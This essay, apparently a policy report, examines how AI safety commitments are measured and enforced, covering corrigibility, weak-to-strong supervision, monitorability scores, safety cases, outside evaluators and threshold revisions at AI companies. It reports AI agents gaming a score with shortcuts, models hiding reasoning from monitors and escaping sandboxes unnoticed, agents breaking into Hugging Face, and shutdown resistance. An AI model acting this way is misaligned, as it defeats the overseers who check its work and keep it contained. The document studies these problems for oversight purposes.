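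*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a more general negative result. In a broad class of environments, no single reward that an agent adds up and maximises can satisfy all five requirements. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety first. The agent would choose an action that scores 1.00 on safety and 0 on the task over one that scores 0.99 on safety and a million on the task. An agent maximising a weighted sum would choose the second action unless the weight on safety were enormous. The ranking avoids the impossibility result, but someone still has to define the safety rewards, and any error in one now overrides every reward ranked below it.

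In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), other researchers drop the requirement that an agent not cause a shutdown, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. They also limit the problem to certain circumstances, which they call C. An agent that persuades its operators to press the shutdown button would violate the 2015 requirements but could meet the new ones, so the change alters what counts as solving the problem. This may well be an improvement, but how strict the new definition is depends on C, because an agent that resists shutdown in all other circumstances would still satisfy it.

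The failure of utility indifference was useful because it showed that "accepts correction" covers several properties, and that an agent can have some without the others. A tester who only pressed the button would pass the indifferent agent without learning about its helper. The formal work has been less useful as a criterion for existing models. Anyone can check a proof about a utility function, but developers train language models without writing one down, so an outsider can't use the proof to determine whether a particular model is corrigible.

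### Performance gap recovered

Another long-standing aim is to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Nobody can yet test this with people and a superhuman AI, so in December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published a substitute experiment in which a weak AI model supervises a stronger one.

They first trained the weak model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the strong model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Their score, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), compares the three results:

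PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of answers right, the student 72 percent, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the copy trained on correct answers. The score becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and that copy is small. If they score 78 and 80 percent, a one-point change in the student's result changes the PGR by 0.5.

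When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap on language tasks. A method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers recovered nearly 80 percent. Ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their substitute differs from supervising a superhuman model in two ways. First, GPT-4 had already read a great deal of human writing about these tasks, so the supervisor only had to draw out an ability that people had demonstrated. There would be no such examples of a superhuman ability. Second, a strong model might copy human errors more readily than a small model's errors, because it has seen so many human errors. PGR is also hard to use as a safety criterion because calculating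 it requires the correct answers, which nobody has when supervising superhuman systems.

Scores have nevertheless risen quickly. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues replaced the supervisor with a method in which the model labels the examples itself, searching for labels that are consistent with one another. On tests of mathematical checking and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct answers, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of around 1. It failed when the labels depended on an arbitrary preference that the model had no way to guess.

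In April 2026 Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent a week adapting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000, the AI agents reached 0.97, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems and 0.47 on new programming problems. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the supervisor. Anthropic detected and excluded these attempts.

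### Goodhart's law and safetywashing

The agents' shortcuts are an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A subtler version affects safety benchmarks. If a score goes up whenever models become more capable, a developer can hit a safety target without doing any safety research.

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlations were high, including about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

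Whether a model meets a calibration target can depend on the formula used to score it. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The Brier score, one common measure of calibration, also improves when a model gets more answers right, and it improved with capability. Another measure, based only on the difference between confidence and accuracy, mostly did not. A company that promised "better-calibrated models" could probably keep its promise, as measured by the Brier score, just by releasing a bigger model.

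A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may cause less harm of some kinds, and a hospital that wants fewer wrong answers has no reason to care whether safety researchers produced the improvement. But the correlation makes the score weaker evidence that safety is keeping up with capability, which a condition for exceeding a capability limit has to show.

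In 2025 Ren and colleagues released MASK, a test that improves on earlier measures of honesty by separating it from knowledge. Researchers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to answer differently. They count the answer as a lie only if it contradicts that belief. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. A developer that had promised to "make models honest" could therefore have shown steady progress on TruthfulQA and little or none on MASK.

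The field as a whole has improved less. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in late 2025 and found that only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Poor construct validity was also common, meaning that many benchmarks may not measure what they are meant to measure. The audit that Kaplan cited in arguing against a loss limit may have the same problem. The strongest of the four Claude models audited got the best alignment score, which could mean that better pretraining makes models safer or that the audit partly measures capability.

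### How researchers score monitorability

Monitorability tends to fall as capability rises, so a developer can't expect it to improve by itself. It also has more than one definition, including two that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 2 December 2026. *Technical primer* defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch the system. A model whose attacks always set off an alarm but whose honest mistakes go unnoticed would do well on the second definition and badly on the first.

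The monitor is usually another AI model. It reads the agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before acting), or both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, scores the result by multiplying two rates:

Score = share of bad behaviour flagged × share of acceptable behaviour passed

A monitor's score can be calculated by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it flags by the share of acceptable behaviour it passes. A monitor that flags 80 percent of bad behaviour and passes 90 percent of acceptable behaviour scores 0.72. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25. This measure is much better than plain accuracy, because if an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of its tasks, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate.

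The score still doesn't show how a monitor would perform in practice. In 1,000 tasks with 10 cases of misbehaviour, the monitor that scores 0.72 would catch eight of the cases and raise 99 false alarms. Whether that is good enough depends on the company having enough staff or AI reviewers to investigate 107 alarms, and on how much harm the two missed cases could do.

OpenAI's tests come in three kinds. In the first, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect that the change influenced the model. In the second, the monitor has to determine how the model reached its answer. In the third, the monitor has to identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, that longer reasoning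 was usually easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code, along with a way to make the first kind of test less sensitive to noise. This makes the measure unusually easy for outsiders to reproduce if they can read a model's full reasoning, but developers often show only a summary.

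By autumn, models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that GPT-6 Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI said was unintentional, and that Pachocki expected monitoring to keep getting harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. An increase in either suggests that a model is harder to monitor. Models with lower pretraining loss could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase control.

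The second finding complicates a more reassuring one from March, when OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning and that this control quickly decreased with more training after pretraining. A developer that used the March result as evidence for a safety milestone would have had to revisit it eight months later.

The first finding matters more for OpenAI's proposed limits. If lower loss makes models harder to monitor, the condition for passing a loss limit becomes harder to meet at each successive limit. This is good for a safety condition, since a developer would have to do real work to satisfy it. It also gives developers a reason to argue for a low pass mark, and nobody has yet proposed one.

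In AISI's own tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Models also got better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

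In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 percent of all runs. The 45 percent figure is the better measure of ability, though 16 percent is closer to what the model would do if someone gave it that instruction. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither figure describes the product that customers use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

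*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each. When several indicators get worse at once, the earliest failed condition in the chain shows where the failure began. Checking each condition separately would make a better release criterion than a single averaged score, because a good result on one condition couldn't compensate for a failure on another.

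### Promises about research programmes

A company can also promise to put effort into safety research, or to reach a result by a certain date. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to superalignment, its four-year programme for controlling AI much smarter than people. This programme produced the weak-to-strong experiments.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to its superalignment team over four years, but it didn't say when the team would get it. OpenAI could have provided 5 percent of the 2023 total each year or saved most of the compute for the last year. Because the pledge was based on the 2023 total, it would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled, the full pledge would be only 5 percent of what it owned. In May 2024, both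 leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI never published an account of the compute it had provided, so outsiders learned about the shortfall from former staff and anonymous sources.

In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Scoring this would require a list of all the model's problems, and anyone with that list wouldn't need interpretability to find them. "By 2027" could also mean by the start of 2027, four weeks from now, or by the end of it.

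A workable substitute would be to plant known flaws in a set of models and count how many the investigators find. Anthropic tried this on a small scale in an exercise it published in March 2025. Three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. A target such as finding 16 of 20 planted flaws would be easy to check, though natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Anthropic has not published a detection rate of this kind for its current models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that all the company's recent system cards include interpretability evidence, which shows that Anthropic uses these methods but not how many problems they miss.

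The Roadmap is the most systematic attempt to make a research programme gradable. Anthropic grades its own progress on the Roadmap's goals and records each change to them.

| Goal | Target date | Status after the update of 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security projects, first phase | 15 May 2026, then 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by its Advanced AI Framework, according to Anthropic on 8 July |
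| Training and auditing Claude in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Finding ways around its own biological-weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Central records of AI development, searched by AI | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; Anthropic has added two areas |

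The goal on biological-weapons filters shows how well a measurable target can work. In February Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. It ran its automated system on eight questions against each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best submission from paid outsiders in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Each took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Someone outside Anthropic with the transcripts could check nearly all of this, but would still have to judge whether the findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

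The goal about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, was harder to grade. In May Anthropic still promised a "systematic oversight process" for its training data and audits validated on deliberately misaligned models. It tried the oversight process on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It tested its audits on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Eighteen days after the deadline, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. A strict grader would call this a miss, but Anthropic published the details needed to judge it, which OpenAI did not do for its 20 percent commitment.

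One of the two goals that Anthropic added in October is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for governing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. This goal would be hard to fail because either document would meet it.

The target dates were also too late. Anthropic had expected to finish most of the Roadmap by the time its models could automate or dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. In November 2026 it announced that it had met that threshold. The central records were not due for another seven weeks, and Anthropic had retired the alignment goal three weeks before the announcement. The systematic alignment assessments that it must carry out at that threshold no longer have a date.

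## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

In November Anthropic decided for itself that it had met its threshold for automated research, and disclosed the decision in a document for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss its thresholds in a risk report every three to six months but sets no separate deadline for announcing that the company has met one.

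Even a precise criterion needs someone to interpret the measurement, someone to announce the result, and a rule that stops either of them from changing the criterion first. Suppose a company has promised to pause if a model scores above 60 on some test, and its new model scores 65. However exact the test is, the company could still avoid the pause by declaring the test faulty, keeping the score to itself, or raising the cut-off to 70.

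### Leaders and internal safety bodies

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's specialists draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. In most cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

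The same officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy where its wording is unclear, receives reports that the company has broken it, and joins the chief executive in proposing amendments. In a legal system, different people would do these jobs. Combining them lets the officer see all the evidence and act on it the same day. But the officer and the chief executive, who make the decision, also have to answer for any revenue lost to a delay.

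Anthropic relies partly on its staff to check these decisions. It gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it. Employees can also report violations anonymously, and at least one executive who receives these complaints does not work under the officer. Internal checks have found problems. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company itself judged that its lapses that year posed minimal risk.

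Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. A model may well notice gaps that people miss, but it can hardly count as an independent judge of whether models like itself are safe.

OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board can overrule the leaders. The group therefore can't stop a model unless the leaders or the board committee agree.

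### OpenAI's safety cases

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, safety cases for advanced AI typically argue that the model is unable to do the harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if it were able, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI could not have argued that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were unable to do so, because it was testing how well they could hack. It would have had to rely on the test environment to contain them. A reviewer could then have asked for a list of every route out of that environment and evidence that each was closed.

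A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, a model can proceed until someone shows that it is dangerous. With a safety case, the model cannot proceed until someone shows that it is safe enough, so gaps in the evidence count against release. If the case fails, the model should stay at its current stage.

The weakness is in who accepts the argument. Reviewers see the evidence chosen by the people who wrote the safety case, plus anything else the reviewers think to request. If the company appoints both the writers and the reviewers, and its leaders want the model released, "safe enough" may come to mean whatever standard the latest model can meet. An outside reviewer would help, but only with enough access to notice what the writers had left out.

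### Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has experimented with outside review more than most developers. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR warned that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that its own review methods would not work against a developer determined to game them.

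The current policy requires reviewers to have experience with tests of dangerous abilities, no financial interest in Anthropic, and reasons to be candid. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it can also request a review. The reviewers receive the whole report, or the sections that match their expertise, with redactions only for legal reasons. They must assess the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

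Anthropic must get a full review only if it has concluded that the model in the report crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report omits information important for judging the risk. So if Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, it would not have to get a review, even though an outside opinion would be most useful in that case.

Reviews can also come after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days after that, so comments could be on time and still appear 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board considers a report.

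The policy does not specify what the company must do if a reviewer disagrees. When METR published its criticism of Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months. Even if METR had also thought the risk from Opus 4.6 was high, the policy would not have required Anthropic to withdraw the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published reviews of both the original and the expected changes. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed both the February and March versions of the model's sabotage report. Keeping the original review public is good practice, because a reader who saw only the corrected report would not learn that the first version had been inadequate.

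The terms of publication matter as much as access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a series of published reviews harder to interpret, because readers cannot know whether a company has blocked others.

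### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic offered better terms that autumn. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions.

An embedded evaluator can see much more than someone who reads a finished report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, question employees and report incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident in July, which arose much earlier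 in development. Much of the risk also depends on things that model tests don't cover, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports its argument.

Evaluators can penalize Anthropic mainly by publicizing what they find, and Anthropic can still limit what they publish, as it did when it redacted METR's assessment of its research pace. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. This is better than having to trust Anthropic, but it falls well short of the outside check described at the start, in which someone with no special access could repeat the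 measurement.

Even without the evidence, an evaluator can correct the impression a company gives. Brinsa notes that METR, which had read the private version of the August risk report, thought it would have been more informative to call the acceleration roughly twofold than less than twofold. Both descriptions fit an estimate of 1.97, but they suggest very different distances from the company's threshold.

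Evaluators also need money. Bot Mutiny reports that METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but the team doing the evaluations might depend heavily on Anthropic. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so Anthropic is negotiating both with organisations it has chosen.

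### Audits required by law

A company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants, but Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Amodei wants legislation to include both auditing and embedded evaluators.

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards, but no similar standards exist for the safety of advanced AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark.

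An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework requires a test before every release, for example, the auditor can compare the dates of tests and releases. Anthropic commissions a review of this kind about once a year, limited to whether it followed its own procedures. To judge whether the procedures were good enough, an auditor would need a standard that did not come from the company.

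If an Illinois auditor found that a developer had skipped a promised test, the finding could also matter in California, which can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. But if the framework promised only to test "as appropriate", the auditor would have little to report. As with financial audits, it also matters who hires the auditor, because an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to interpret a vague promise generously.

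### What three scorecards can see

Outsiders without special access have tried to compare companies systematically. In August 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they kept their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. In December 2025 METR checked which of nine elements appeared in 12 companies' safety policies. The same month, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

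| Assessment | Evidence | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Published policies | Whether each of nine elements is present | Accountability measures in all 12; capability thresholds in 9; conditions for halting development in 8 |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Published frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance | Scores from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 |
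| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of what companies did | A rubric for eight commitments | Best score 83 percent; average just over half |

METR found that all 12 policies include something on accountability, while SaferAI's median score for risk governance was only 20 percent. These results are compatible because METR checked whether an element was present, so a stated intention to explore outside oversight counted, whereas the SaferAI researchers looked for particular arrangements. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic was the exception on that last criterion, with 75 percent.

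The low totals are partly explained by the industry's youth. The SaferAI researchers compared it with industries that have had decades to develop their practices, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion. That is three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another. This combined score was 75 percent for risk governance but only 39 percent for risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do the analysis well.

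Both assessments examined what companies promised, so a company that promised monthly tests and skipped them would score better on both than one that promised nothing and tested every week. The SaferAI researchers warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does. They also warn that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring what companies do, but they could score only what companies had disclosed. This limit matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A company that got zero might have had poor security, or it might have had good security and kept the details from potential thieves. An embedded evaluator could tell which was true. None of the three scorecards could have shown that a company had misread its own threshold, because that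 requires the private test results.

### The security requirement of May 2025

A company can also meet a criterion by changing it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a policy footnote about ASL-3 security, its standard for protecting model weights. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 and applied that standard for the first time, as a precaution, without having determined that the model required it.

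The footnote listed attackers whom the security did not have to stop. Before the change, the only insiders it explicitly listed were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as employees working for a capable foreign intelligence service. The new version listed all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Those people are more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, which defeats the protections for any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them would not change the risk much. For automated research, the company expected the danger to come from AI systems sabotaging it from inside, which does not require theft either.

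The explanation is reasonable about which route is more likely, but less convincing about numbers, because one thief can supply many users. An employee who copied the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. Anthropic could not fix this the way it can fix a jailbreak. How much this matters depends on how likely such a theft is, which the changelog does not estimate.

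The requirement became weaker under the test for a meaning shift. A security system that a sophisticated insider could defeat without help from a foreign state would have failed the old standard but passed the new one. The timing makes Anthropic's motive hard to judge. A company about to apply a standard for the first time might change it because close examination showed that part of it was unnecessary, or because the company realised it could not meet the standard in time. Anthropic published the revision and its reasons, but outsiders had only eight days to object and no formal way to do so.

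### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Business agreements can also let one party decide whether a threshold has been crossed, even when both sides have lawyers. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI's board was to determine when the company had reached AGI, as defined in its Charter. The board could therefore decide when Microsoft's rights stopped extending to new technology.

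In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. Profits are far easier to check than whether a system outperforms people at most work, but they measure commercial success. OpenAI could build a system that met its original definition of AGI and give it away, or earn $100 billion from a popular product that did not come close to meeting it.

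In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement again, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel kept one party from judging its own case, but the experts would still have had to agree on what counts as "most economically valuable work" and how to compare a system with people at it.

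After seven years, the two companies had found it easier to agree on dates and a sum of money than on how to recognise AGI. Under the present terms, which they announced in April 2026, the payments no longer depend on that judgment. OpenAI shares revenue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how its technology progresses. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

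That was a sensible outcome for a contract about revenue, which can work without mentioning AGI. A safety commitment cannot replace its trigger with a date so easily, because the danger may arrive before that date. But unlike most safety policies, the contract prevented OpenAI from changing its definition of AGI without Microsoft's agreement.

### Revising criteria and binding them

There are good reasons to let developers revise their criteria. Anthropic's first policy required a fixed safety margin that its tests could not measure, and its required testing schedule encouraged rushed work. Keeping either requirement would have made the policy look stricter without making anyone safer. GovAI does not expect current frameworks to remain suitable as models become more capable, and it warns the industry against settling on one approach too early.

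A company that may revise a criterion whenever it likes is not really bound by it. The company is most likely to notice flaws in a criterion that is about to cost it money, and may never look for flaws in one that costs it nothing. Revisions will therefore tend to loosen the rules, even if each one is well founded. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. If a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it revised a criterion because it learned something or because it wanted to avoid a commitment.

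The two sides disagree mostly about which error is worse. If a company has to keep a mistaken criterion for a few months, it may delay a harmless model and lose customers to a competitor. If it can drop a sound criterion overnight, a dangerous model may go on sale before anyone can object. The company can often earn back the money it loses from the first error, but the public may not be able to undo the harm from the second. That is a good reason to make criteria harder to loosen than to tighten, but not to prohibit changing them.

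### Amendment rules that allow for both

At present, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule and rely on it the same day.

A notice period would prevent this. If stricter rules took effect at once and weaker ones after 90 days, the security revision of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. Anthropic would have had to meet the original standard for Opus 4, delay the release, or explain publicly why it was making an exception. The threshold for automated research that Anthropic adopted on 8 July 2026 was harder to meet than the previous one, which made the rule weaker, so it would not have applied until 6 October. The August risk report,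 which covered the models of 15 July, would have had to use the earlier threshold.

Someone has to decide which changes count as weakening, and many changes are stricter in some respects and weaker in others. When Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026, it lowered how severe the weapon had to be but raised how much the model had to help. A workable rule would be to apply the test for a meaning shift and treat a change as a weakening if the new version would require less of the company after at least one plausible event. The company would then apply both versions for 90 days and follow the stricter one in each case.

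Published comparisons make such changes easier to find. Anthropic's policy page offers a marked-up comparison for most recent versions, but not for version 3.0, a complete rewrite for which readers most needed one. Anthropic's archive of former Roadmap goals also keeps the original wording beside the outcome. A comparison of wording may not show a change's effect, because a single word in a footnote may matter more than ten new pages. A company could also list which of its last five models would have met the old criterion and which would have met the new one. Evaluators with access to the private test results could check the list.

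Outside consent is the strongest protection against weakened thresholds, but it is also the hardest to arrange. The simplest step would be to require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for any weakening, as is already required for the choice of reviewers. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, so its consent would reassure outsiders less than an evaluator's or a regulator's. A regulator could have the power to reject a weaker threshold within the notice period, and the change would take effect if the regulator did nothing. Staff at a small agency would then have to study only the changes that worried them.

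Real emergencies would need an exception. If a security rule blocked an urgent repair, for example, the company could suspend the rule immediately with an embedded evaluator's agreement, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the board and the outside body renewed it. A more serious problem is that some companies would probably make weaker promises if they knew they could not easily loosen them later. Regulators could limit this by setting a minimum standard, and customers and employees would at least be comparing promises that companies could not withdraw just before having to keep them.
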